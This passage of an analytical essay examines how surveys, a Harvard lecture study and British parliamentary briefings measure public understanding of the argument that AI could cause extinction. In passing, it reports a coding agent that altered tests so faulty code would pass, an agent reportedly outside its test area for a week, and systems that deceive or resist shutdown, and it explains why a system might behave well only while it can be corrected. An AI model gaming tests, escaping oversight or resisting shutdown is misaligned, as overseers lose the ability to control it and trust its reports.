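Some questions mix misuse with loss of control. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for an American campaign group, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, giving developing weapons of mass destruction and blackmailing users as examples. Sixty-three percent said yes, 17 percent said no and 20 percent were unsure. Respondents could say yes whether they pictured a criminal using AI to blackmail people or an AI system blackmailing them on its own initiative. The total matches Politico's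 63 percent, but the claim here is much weaker.

A pollster can better gauge whether people follow the argument by testing their knowledge. In a survey of American adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under half could accurately judge AI's ability to deceive humans, and even fewer could judge its ability to act to prevent people from shutting it down. The second item concerns step three of the argument. Half of the adults also thought it very likely that advanced AI would do significant harm to humanity if companies developed it "without proper safeguards", a phrase that makes it awkward to say no.

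People with high knowledge scores were more likely to regard the risks as good reasons not to develop advanced AI. Knowledge may lead to concern, but the choice of questions could also produce this result. On questions about deception and shutdown, the alarming answer may well be correct, so worried people could guess right more often than relaxed people. Scores would then rise with worry even if nobody knew anything. A test of this kind needs some questions for which the reassuring answer is correct.

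Asking respondents how much they know about AI is no substitute for testing them. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey in which people's knowledge of AI did not match their own estimate of it, as one would expect from research on the illusion of explanatory depth.

### Agreeing with both sides and judging an imaginary law

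Survey researchers measure acquiescence bias by giving a statement to one half of a sample and its opposite to the other half.

In the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested whether Americans tended to agree with whatever statement a poll offered. About 60 percent agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. In a comparable group, about 57 percent agreed with the opposite statement, that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. Without any bias towards agreeing, the two figures could not add up to more than 100. They add up to 117, so if the bias affected both statements equally, each gained 8 or 9 points from people who would have agreed with either.

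People do this partly because agreeing is polite and takes less effort than looking for an objection. Some respondents also assume that a researcher wouldn't read out a statement unless it had some merit. People are more likely to agree when the topic is unfamiliar, because they have no opinion of their own that might conflict with the statement.

Acquiescence bias can affect polls on the Center for AI Safety's sentence because they ask people whether they agree with it. If the bias shifted answers as much as in the crime example, then without it about 50 percent would agree and 35 percent would disagree, instead of 59 and 26. Acquiescence could easily turn a plurality into a majority, but it would have to be unusually strong to account for the whole lead of agreement over disagreement.

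Most of the polls of autumn 2026 are less vulnerable to this problem. Politico asked people to choose a level of risk, and Quinnipiac's comparison of humans with AI agents has no "agree" option. But people will also give opinions about things they know nothing about, and asking them to choose between alternatives does not prevent that.

In a classic study from the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that never existed. About a third gave an opinion. When interviewers began by asking whether people had an opinion, fewer than one in ten gave one. *The Washington Post* put the question to a national sample in 1995, and 43 percent took a side, with 24 percent for repeal and 19 percent against.

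These people probably had a reason for the answers they chose. Someone who had never heard of the Public Affairs Act could guess from its name that it gave the government more to do, and answer according to what they thought of government. Their answer would then reflect a real attitude to government rather than an opinion of the Act.

The comparison is imperfect, because AI is real and by September 2026 most Americans had heard something about its dangers. But people can deal with an unfamiliar question about AI in the same way. Those with no view on whether a highly capable system would resist correction could answer from their views on technology companies, job losses or the general direction of the world. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were concerned about human survival and 25 percent were not. Only 2 percent gave neither answer, although AI researchers who spend an hour on whether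 future machines could threaten humanity often contradict themselves.

Pollsters could easily add Bishop's screening question to a poll about AI. It would reduce improvised answers, but it would also exclude people who have a real but modest opinion and are too shy to claim one. It would still include people who are certain that robots always turn on their makers.

### Asking without mentioning AI

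An unprompted question largely avoids both problems because it gives respondents no statement to agree with and no list to choose from. The best-known series comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival. The Observatory asks Americans to "list three events, in order of probability", that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years".

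A person who includes AI or something similar in the three is classed as "aware", and everyone else as "unaware". "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" does not. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results so far, each from about 300 adults recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies.

| Survey | Share who named AI |
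|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026 | 34% |

With 300 people per survey, chance alone can move these figures by several points. If each survey used a random sample, the latest rise of 10 points has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300), or about 3.7 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points.

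By the same calculation, the increase from 12 to 15 percent between April 2023 and April 2024 could easily be due to chance, but the increase from 7 to 34 percent over the whole period is far too large for chance to explain.

The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is rising faster. It rose by 9 points in the 20 months before December 2025 and by 10 points in the shorter period since then. But both increases depend on the December 2025 survey. If the true figure then was 27 percent instead of 24, the increases would be 12 and 7 points, and most of the acceleration would disappear.

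All of this assumes random samples, but Prolific's participants are volunteers. They spend a lot of time online and may hear more about AI than other Americans, in which case 34 percent is too high for the country. A constant bias would affect the trend less than the level, but the bias might change between surveys, since people who follow technology closely could also react more strongly to a summer of alarming news. The Observatory calls its method rough, notes that some participants do not take every question seriously, and says that the 34 percent does not mean much by itself.

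He still prefers the method to asking for a probability. The group also asked for a probability, but he remarked in an earlier post by Existential Risk Observatory that many people would "just give a number (sometimes high)" even if they did not see the existential risk of AI at all. Grace and Young's participants, whose estimates changed with the format of the answer box, seem to have done something similar. But the group's two measures usually moved in the same direction over time, so the probabilities were not pure noise.

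### What a place in the top three means

A commenter on that post objected that a list of three items shows how people rank the causes of extinction, not how likely they think each one is. One person might think that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction but leave it out because nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic all seem more likely. Another might think extinction is almost impossible but put AI third because they can't think of a better answer. The Observatory would call the first person unaware and the second aware.

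The author accepted the point but doubted that it made much difference. He replied that most people regard human extinction as almost absurd and that very few have three other serious candidates for its cause in mind.

British evidence suggests that limiting the number of answers may hide some concern about AI. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Climate change appeared on 58 percent of the lists, nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction on 42 percent, pandemics on 37 percent, and cosmic events such as asteroids on 25 percent. AI appeared on 9 percent, about as often as natural disasters. Around nine in ten respondents gave exactly three answers. Some surely did so only because the form had three blanks,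 but anyone who would have put AI fourth had no way to show it.

Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto did not raise concerns about it. Rethink Priorities suggests that these voters had room on their lists for something less obvious because they rarely mentioned climate change.

The same thing could happen over time. The Observatory's series began in December 2022, when COVID-19 was still fresh in people's memories. If fewer Americans now think of pandemics, more could name AI without anybody becoming more afraid of it. This is unlikely to explain all of the rise from 7 to 34 percent, but it could explain some of it. Publishing the other answers alongside the AI figure would show how much.

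Comparing the British survey with an earlier one helps to show how naming AI affects people's answers. In 2023 YouGov gave British people a list of possible causes of extinction and let them choose up to three. About 17 percent chose AI or robots, nearly twice the share who thought of it unaided a year later. Most other major threats did not get a higher share with the list. For example, 38 percent chose climate change from YouGov's list, while 58 percent mentioned it without one, partly because people who used the list picked only about two items each.

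Rethink Priorities offers two explanations. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible once somebody mentions it. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on a pollster's list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. If the second explanation is right, some of the rise in the American series may have occurred because people became less embarrassed to name AI. An American who wrote "AI" in 2022 might have felt foolish, but by the autumn of 2026 the heads of AI companies were themselves naming it as a threat.

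The label "aware" can also be misleading. The security engineer who knows the whole argument and rejects step four would have no reason to list AI among the most likely causes of extinction, so the Observatory would record her as unaware. The man who thinks that robots always turn on their makers would write "robots" and count as aware. The retired nurse would also count as aware if she wrote "AI" instead of "pandemic". Naming AI unprompted shows that a person already connects it with extinction, which agreeing with a pollster's statement does not, but the connection may have come from a film.

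Naming AI unprompted doesn't show how likely someone thinks extinction is. In 2026, 34 percent of the Observatory's participants named AI unprompted, and 33 percent of the ABC poll's respondents saw a high risk that it would cause extinction. The match is a coincidence, and different people could easily have given the two answers. Pollsters could learn more by asking everyone who names AI to write a sentence or two about how it would cause extinction. The answers would separate people who describe a system that nobody can switch off from those who describe a terrorist using a chatbot.

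## A survey before and after a Harvard lecture (March 2026)

On 11 March 2026, an audience at the Harvard Science Center answered the same questions just before and just after a lecture. Pollsters rarely know what their respondents have heard about AI, but here everyone heard the same talk. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Greg Kestin, a physicist and Harvard's associate director of science education, moderated. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so they were assessing their own event.

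Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. He and Kestin then talked for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better than earlier kinds of AI at interpreting human values.

*Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), an account of the evening in the student newspaper The Tech, reports that Soares used evolution to explain step two of the argument. Evolution gave humans a drive for sex, which reliably led to children until humans invented contraception. When someone asked about research into how AI systems reach their conclusions, he replied that it was progressing too slowly to keep up. Soares was there to answer objections, whereas Grace and Young's survey showed people objections without answers,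 and most of them lowered their estimates of the risk.

### Who changed their answers

The main question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Participants chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent. They also rated their confidence and said how far they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. About 180 people attended. The survey received 129 responses before the event and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares matched the before and after responses of 89 people.

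The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent and the mean from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median exaggerates the change because people chose ranges, each counted as its midpoint, and the median moved up by just one range. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one after the lecture, and 6 chose a lower one.

| Had heard or read about the argument | People | Up | Same | Down | Average change (points) |
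|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all. By subtraction, that person must have moved up. Sixty percent of those who had heard a little moved up and none moved down, while no self-described expert moved up. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. It rose most, by 0.80, among those who had heard a little.

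The audience was already worried before the talk. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answered almost the same question, without the assumption about companies, and their median was 5 percent. The audience's estimates before the talk had no significant correlation with how much people had heard about the argument. A modest correlation could easily go undetected among 89 people, but newcomers apparently arrived about as worried as people who had read a great deal, so the first estimates probably weren't based on detailed knowledge of the argument.

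### A ratio of 3,734 to 1

Kestin and Soares give the upward shift a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. They exclude the 54 people who didn't shift and treat each of the other 35 as a coin toss that landed "up" or "down". A fair coin produces a given sequence of 29 ups and 6 downs with probability (1/2)^35. A coin that lands "up" with probability 29/35, or about 83 percent, produces the same sequence with probability (29/35)^29 × (6/35)^6, which is 3,734 times as high.

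The method is easier to see in the smaller groups. Nine of the people who had heard a little changed their answers, all upwards. A coin that always lands on "up" fits this result best. It would be certain to produce nine ups, whereas a fair coin would do so one time in 512 (2^9), so the ratio for that group is 512 to 1. Two experts changed their answers, both downwards, which gives a ratio of 4 to 1, the same strength of evidence for a biased coin as tossing two heads in a row.

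Choosing the coin's bias after seeing the tosses overstates the evidence for it. Nobody had predicted 83 percent, and a coin chosen to fit the results will always fit them better than a fair one unless they split evenly. A stricter calculation averages over every possible bias, treating each as equally likely beforehand. This lowers the ratio to about 590 to 1, which is still strong evidence that the audience tended to move up.

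This is not evidence about why they moved. A fair coin represents people who waver at random between neighbouring answers, and ruling that out still leaves every cause that would push most people in the same direction.

### Learning, deference and social pressure

None of the survey's questions tested comprehension, so it would record the same change for people who changed their answers for different reasons. Suppose that three people in the hall each move from the 40 to 60 percent range to the one above. A schoolteacher now understands why a system that people train by rewarding its behaviour might end up with a goal they didn't intend. Her husband couldn't follow that explanation, but he noticed that the speaker had worked on the problem for over a decade and had an answer to everything. Their neighbour thinks the rest of the audience is convinced and doesn't want to be the odd one out.

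The larger shift among newcomers doesn't help distinguish between these explanations. Newcomers have the most to learn, but they also have the least knowledge to weigh against the speaker's opinion, and they are probably the least attached to their first answer.

Kestin and Soares interpret the changes as belief updating. Their evidence is that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which suggests greater clarity rather than confusion. They may well be right that most of these people changed their beliefs. But the husband changed his belief too, which was reasonable if he thinks Soares is a good judge. Hearing an expert sound sure of himself could easily have made him more confident as well. The changes in estimates and confidence were also only weakly correlated, at 0.29.

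Kestin helped to show that listeners can badly misjudge how much they have learned. For *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019), which he co-wrote, researchers randomly assigned Harvard physics students to either a polished lecture or a class where they first tried to solve the problems in small groups, then swapped the groups for the next class. The students rated how much they felt they had learned and then answered 12 multiple-choice questions (Reuell, 2019, *Study shows students in 'active learning' classrooms learn more than they think*). They felt they had learned more from the lectures but scored higher after the problem-solving classes. One explanation is that listeners mistake the smoothness of a lecture for their own grasp of the material (Deslauriers, 2020, *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*).

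That result doesn't hold everywhere. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they learned more from active sessions than from lectures, perhaps because experienced students judge their own learning better. But the people whose confidence rose most at Harvard were newcomers who had spent most of an hour listening.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge many of the survey's weaknesses. The audience chose to attend an event with a provocative title, and the matched sample includes only about half of them. Some people may have felt pressure to report a higher risk after a talk arguing for one, which anonymous answers reduce but do not remove. The ranges are wide, the expert group is very small, participants rated their own familiarity, and the survey covered only one event with one speaker. Kestin and Soares do not list the lack of a comprehension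 test as a weakness.

They also don't discuss the fact that they asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who was surprised by much of the talk might have decided that they had heard only "a little" before it. If people whose views shifted were more likely to do this, some of the difference between newcomers and people already familiar with the subject would come from when the question was asked.

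### Explaining it back

Teach-back, the medical practice of asking listeners to explain what they were told in their own words, would distinguish the schoolteacher from her husband. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, advises doctors to avoid asking "Do you understand?" because patients are likely to say yes whether or not they do. It suggests asking, for example, what the patient will tell their partner about the visit. A patient who repeats the doctor's words may not have understood, so the doctor explains it differently and asks again.

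For research, someone has to score the explanations. In *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020), a researcher listened to what the doctor told each of 483 patients leaving a Dutch emergency department. The researcher then asked the patient about the diagnosis, the treatment, the follow-up appointments and the symptoms that should bring them back, and scored each answer from 1 (no comprehension) to 4 (complete). The researcher skipped any topic the doctor had not covered.

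After an ordinary discharge, 49 percent of patients had a gap in their understanding of at least one topic. In a later group, whose nurses had asked them to explain the information back and corrected their mistakes, 11.9 percent did. The two groups came from different months and were not randomized, so other differences may have contributed. The most common gap after an ordinary discharge, found in 41 percent of patients, was in knowing which symptoms meant they should return for care. That topic comes closest to the third level of understanding because it concerns what to do if something happens.

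Patients' own impressions of how well they understood would have been a poor substitute. *Patient Comprehension of Emergency Department Care and Instructions* (2009) found that patients whose understanding was deficient noticed any difficulty only 20 percent of the time. *The impact of teach-back on comprehension of discharge instructions and satisfaction* (2015), a randomised trial, found that teach-back improved patients' understanding of how to look after themselves at home, but not how well they thought they understood.

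At a lecture, each listener could spend five minutes writing to a friend who missed it, explaining why anyone would expect superintelligence to kill people. No one should correct the listeners before their explanations are scored, because correcting mistakes is also teaching. Scorers should give no credit for repeating the contraception example unless the listener explains how it relates to AI.

### Cases that the speaker never mentioned

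A good paraphrase can still come from memory. AHRQ notes that many patients who correctly say how much medicine to take, and when, make mistakes when asked to demonstrate the dose. The equivalent test for an argument is a new inference question, in which respondents say what follows in a case the speaker did not discuss.

The Tech reports that Soares described a coding agent that was told to fix a program but sometimes changed the tests instead, so that the faulty program would pass. In a new question, researchers might describe a tutoring system that raises pupils' marks by setting easier exams, and ask which step of the argument this supports. The answer is step two, because the system pursues something its makers did not intend. The example doesn't show that people could not switch the system off.

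Trusting Soares would not help the husband much here. He knows the speaker's conclusion, but he has to work out for himself what the argument implies about a tutoring system. Some of the correct answers should be reassuring, so that he can't score well just by being worried.

The nearest precedent is the 12 questions that Deslauriers and colleagues gave their physics students, though these tested the main concepts of each class and not specifically new cases. Researchers at a lecture would need two sets of questions. Half the audience would answer set A before the talk and set B after it, and the other half would do the reverse, so that an easier second set wouldn't be mistaken for learning.

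### Passing for the other side

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, which a critic of a view can pass without accepting any of it. The name comes from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. In the version quoted in LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests*, Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was only pretending to be a liberal.

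In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) turned this test into an experiment on veganism, Brexit and Covid-19 vaccines. For each topic, about 200 British participants, half from each side, wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. The researchers put the reasons into the first person and removed sarcasm. New participants from both sides then rated how strongly they agreed with each reason, without knowing which side its writer was on.

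An imitation passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as they typically agreed with reasons from their own side. Between 54 and 71 percent passed, depending on the topic and the side. Under a stricter rule, which required raters to choose "agree" or "strongly agree", only 32 percent of the vegans' imitations passed, largely because non-vegans were lukewarm even about reasons for eating meat that other non-vegans had written. People who said they often read about a topic or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass.

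*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a version closer to Caplan's. In it, 746 Americans read a mix of real and fake statements, guessed which were which, and earned a bonus for guessing well.

After a talk like Soares's, researchers could ask people who doubt the argument to write the case for it, and people who accept it to write the case against it. The security engineer should do well, since she knows what her opponents think and why. A man who accepts the conclusion because experts are frightened would struggle to write the case she would make.

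But his account of his own side might score better than it deserves. Brand and colleagues deliberately asked for reasons that people might give, whether or not they were good ones, and many people who fear AI would agree that the experts are frightened. A test of understanding should use judges who can state the argument themselves, and ask them whether each text gets it right. The exercise should also come last, because taking the test may change how people see the other side. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) uses a game version to reduce hostility between opponents.

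### Asking again after some weeks

Social pressure should weaken once people leave the hall, so if the neighbour answers the survey again alone a month later, his estimate may well drop back. A lasting rise would make social pressure a less likely explanation, but it would not show whether people had learned something or were deferring to the speaker, since the husband may still trust Soares. About two-thirds of the effect of Scott Alexander's essays lasted a month, but nobody knows how much of that lasting effect came from understanding.

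So the second survey should ask for an explanation as well as a number. Explanations can fade within days. When Mahajan and colleagues telephoned patients after two to four days, the share with a gap in their knowledge had risen from 11.9 to 34.1 percent among those who had received teach-back, and from 49 to 53.1 percent in the other group. *Teach-back*, a systematic review, found that 95 percent of studies reported benefits from the method but that most measured learning only immediately afterwards.

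Longer intervals are practical. *The Jigsaw teaching method compared to traditional teaching*, a randomised trial on anatomy and physiology, tested students before the teaching, straight afterwards and three months later. Most students' scores rose a lot and then fell by a smaller amount. The two groups' scores hardly differed, but 87 percent of the traditionally taught students believed the activity would improve their grades, compared with 42 percent of the Jigsaw students.

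Someone who keeps the higher estimate but can no longer explain it has forgotten the reasons for it. They may have understood those reasons fully on the night of the lecture, so the researchers also need the explanation each person gave that night.

### A sample test

The test below covers the five-step argument. Participants first read an instruction to assume that steps one to four are true, whether or not they believe them. The first two questions test whether they can follow the steps, the next two whether they grasp the implications, and the last two whether they see the practical consequences.

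| Question | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why can't developers be sure what goals a system has? | "They reward how it behaves, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour." | "Nobody can see what is going on inside it." | "Programmers make mistakes." |
| 2. How do the steps lead to a risk of extinction? | "It may want something we don't, it gains by stopping us from interfering, and we couldn't reliably stop it." | "It may want something we don't, and it's cleverer than us." | "Machines always turn on people in the end." |
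| 3. A superintelligence's only goal is to be switched off. Would it resist being switched off? | "No. Staying on helps with most goals, but it would defeat this one." | "No, I don't think so." | "Yes. Every AI wants to survive." |
| 4. A weak system behaves well for two years, and then its makers turn it into a superintelligence. How reassuring are the two years? | "Not very. Even with the wrong goals, it had reason to behave while we could switch it off." | "Not very. It might change." | "Very. It has proved itself." |
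| 5. Which law would do more about the danger: compulsory tests before a company sells a system, or compulsory permission before it trains one? | "Permission. The danger starts when the system first runs, before anyone sells it." | "Permission, because it's stricter." | "Tests before sale, as with cars." |
| 6. Name an AI product that the argument gives no reason to ban, and say why. | "Software that reads X-rays. It does one job, and we can switch it off." | "Software that reads X-rays, because it saves lives." | "None. All AI will end up killing us." |

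Two people should score each answer without seeing the participant's estimate of the risk. The model answers give them a shared standard. Having such a standard helped physicians agree more often when they judged patients' competence. An answer that is not in the table can still earn 2 points if its reason follows from the steps. On question 5, for example, someone might say that neither law would help much because a company in another country could build the system anyway.

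The security engineer could score 12 while estimating the risk to be almost zero. The civil servant who recommended tests before sale would probably get all 8 points on the first four questions and none on the fifth. Someone who gave vague answers throughout could get nearly the same total as the civil servant, so researchers should report the three levels separately.

Question 6 also tests for a misreading that bothers Soares. He told the Harvard audience that people could keep self-driving cars, medical AI and even chatbots. A listener who remembered this could name one of them, but would still need to give a reason to earn the second point. According to The Tech, he also complained that many people take the title of his book, which begins with "If", to mean that humanity is doomed.

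## Briefings of British parliamentarians (2024 to 2026)

Most British lawmakers have never shown as much interest in AI and extinction as the Harvard audience, who had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, cold-emails lawmakers, meets those who reply and explains the danger, typically in 45 minutes. It then asks them to sign a public statement.

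Leticia García Martínez leads this work and has published two reports on it. The first, from May 2025, covers briefings of more than 70 parliamentarians, split about evenly between the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. One in three agreed to support the campaign. The second, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that by February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them to staff alone, and the campaign had more than 100 supporters.

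In the first period, 80 to 85 percent of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI. Many had used ChatGPT occasionally, perhaps for help with a speech. An MP usually has three to five staff, most of them busy with constituents' problems, so nobody in the office has time to read about superintelligence. The briefing was probably the first full explanation of the argument that many of these lawmakers had heard.

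### The statement and the bill

The first of the statement's three short paragraphs reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The second praises specialised AI, such as systems for medicine, and adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

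By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. That count comes from an assessment of the campaign by two members of the group Torchbearer Community, one of whom writes as lgonza. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, gave the total as "more than 125".

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, introduced a bill to ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted it. The bill would create new criminal offences, restrict precursors of superintelligence and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back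 it. The government declined, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Parliament set the bill's next debate for 13 November. Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would go little further.

Burnham has since moved closer to the campaign's view of the danger, but not to its proposed remedy. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI could soon improve itself without human direction, and that people must always keep control of it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* credits this warning to his conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, so it cannot be attributed to ControlAI's briefings.

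### Polite audiences

García Martínez writes in her first report that politicians are courteous and seldom tell visitors that their idea is stupid or that the meeting was a waste of time. She therefore gives little weight to praise and looks at what they do afterwards. She counts it as a good sign if a lawmaker supports the campaign publicly, introduces her to a colleague or offers to sponsor an event in Parliament.

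Courtesy bias is survey researchers' term for telling people what they would like to hear. It resembles acquiescence bias but depends on who is asking. Howard Schuman, who later ran the experiment on crime and social conditions, studied something close to it with Jean Converse in face-to-face interviews with Black residents of Detroit in 1968. When the interviewer was white, 35 percent said they could trust most white people, compared with 7 percent when the interviewer was Black. Answers to questions about people's own background hardly differed.

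Detroit had seen a deadly riot the year before, so some residents may have had stronger reasons than courtesy to be careful. A member of the House of Lords has little to fear from a campaigner. But a smaller version of the same effect is likely in the briefings, because the residents' answers changed on questions where a frank answer might have offended the interviewer. A frank answer to "Did you find this useful?" or "Do you follow?" might also offend the campaigner who asks.

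Supporting a campaign in public is riskier than giving a compliment, since journalists and opponents can bring it up later. When García Martínez and her colleagues first tested the statement, MPs and staffers told them that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Politeness alone was evidently not enough to get a signature, since two in three lawmakers in the first period did not give their support, even though the people asking had just been pleasant company for 45 minutes.

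### What lawmakers misunderstood

García Martínez's reports also record remarks from the meetings. These anecdotes were chosen by a campaigner to help other campaigners, and they don't show how common each mistake was. But they are among the few available examples of lawmakers reacting to the argument in private.

Several involve the first level of understanding, which is following the steps of the argument. García Martínez found lawmakers very surprised to learn that engineers do not program AI systems to deceive users or resist shutdown when they do so. Anyone who believes that engineers write a system's behaviour line by line cannot follow step two, and will naturally assume that an engineer can fix the problem by deleting the relevant code.

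A staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. This doesn't address the first step of the argument, which is about what companies are trying to build. The staffer may have meant that a technology so poor at recipes is nowhere near superintelligence, which is a better objection, but it is a forecast and needs evidence beyond the recipes. García Martínez thinks such people lack a gut feeling for what is coming, and jokes that seeing one robot do a backflip does more to give them that feeling than any polished pitch. She may be right, and the backflip could turn what Newman called a notional assent into a real one, but it doesn't explain why a machine would resist correction.

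Others assumed that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. This is a failure at the second level, grasping the implications, and the student made the same mistake when he asked why anyone would program a machine to hate people. She answers that a system need only work out, correctly, that its developers' plan is not the best way to reach its own long-term goals.

One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop it from building a system with unacceptable risks, since that is what boards are for. This also belongs mainly to the second level, because the parliamentarian missed the implication that a builder's good character offers little protection. Directors can halt a project only if they know something is wrong. Ahmed writes that in July 2026 one of OpenAI's agents was reportedly outside its test area for a week before the company realised.

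García Martínez suggests replying by asking whether boards always prevent harm. Most people will admit that they do not, and the conversation can continue. But they would say the same about the boards of banks. Someone persuaded this way has learned that directors are fallible, and may conclude that AI companies need better directors.

The third level, seeing the practical consequences, comes up in the second report. A parliamentarian interrupted an explanation halfway through to ask for something practical, pointing out that a lawmaker could "go home very aware" and have no idea what step to take next. By the definition used here, this parliamentarian had not reached the third level. That was partly because the briefing had not got that far, and García Martínez now brings up possible next steps earlier. A single backbencher can also do very little about superintelligence. The remark was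 still perceptive, because the parliamentarian recognised the gap, while the civil servant who recommended tests before sale had no such doubt and made the worse mistake.

Some lawmakers who gave discouraging answers may have understood the argument but been pessimistic about governments. They said that Parliament had not even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet, so it had no hope of managing superintelligence.

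### Inferential distance

She attributes many of these failures to inferential distance, the number of steps of reasoning between what the listener already accepts and what the speaker wants them to accept. The term is from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. Yudkowsky thinks that people habitually underestimate this distance. In a small band of hunter-gatherers, someone who found a new oasis did not need to explain what an oasis was or why water was worth having. Everyone shared that background, so one new fact was enough. A modern specialist may be ten steps ahead of the audience and still talk as though one step were enough. The audience hears a bizarre claim with no support, and the specialist thinks the audience is slow.

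Yudkowsky says that when an explanation fails, the speaker usually goes back one step but should have gone back two or more. For example, to find it plausible that an AI system might pretend to behave well, a listener has to know that training rewards behaviour, that different goals can produce the same behaviour, and that a system might be able to tell when people are in a position to correct it. A campaigner who begins with the pretence will sound as if she is describing a film. García Martínez therefore explains how developers make AI systems before she mentions scheming.

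The diagnosis fits the lawmakers who thought an engineer must have programmed the deception, because they lacked one piece of background and could move on once they had it. It fits the remark about company boards less well, because that parliamentarian needed to apply what they had heard to an institution they already knew. A longer account of neural networks would not have helped.

It also tempts speakers to believe that every doubt comes from distance. A speaker who believes this will keep explaining and never discover that a listener, like the security engineer who rejects step four, has understood the argument and disagrees.

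A long explanation is also hard to fit into the 45 minutes a lawmaker has between other appointments. García Martínez advises campaigners to keep the pitch light on detail and to use short phrases that a lawmaker will remember, such as the line that AI is "grown, not built". A phrase like this can remind a lawmaker of an explanation, but they may also learn the phrase without understanding the reasoning behind it.

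### What a signature shows

García Martínez calls a public stance a "verifiable signal" that lawmakers understand the issue, care about it and want others to know. A public stance plausibly shows that they care and want others to know, but it is much weaker evidence that they understand the issue.

None of the text's three paragraphs contains a step of the argument. The opening sentence reports what other people have said, so a lawmaker who thought those people were wrong could still accept it as accurate. The text gives no reason for its claim that superintelligence would compromise security. The closing request concerns a promise the government had already made, and it doesn't commit the signatory to a ban. A Labour MP could support the request out of loyalty to the manifesto, and a Conservative could support it to embarrass the government. Sobel's bill goes much further, which may be one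 reason the letter supporting it had fewer names.

The order of the pitch also matters. In her first report, García Martínez describes opening with the Center for AI Safety's statement and its list of signatories, and only then explaining why these people are worried. She advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause extinction, because the lawmaker will ask "How so?" and she lacks the standing to answer convincingly on her own. Lawmakers read down the list, and some remark that even Bill Gates is on it. This is a sensible way to get a hearing, but a lawmaker who was persuaded by the list and stopped concentrating soon afterwards could sign as readily as one who followed the whole explanation.

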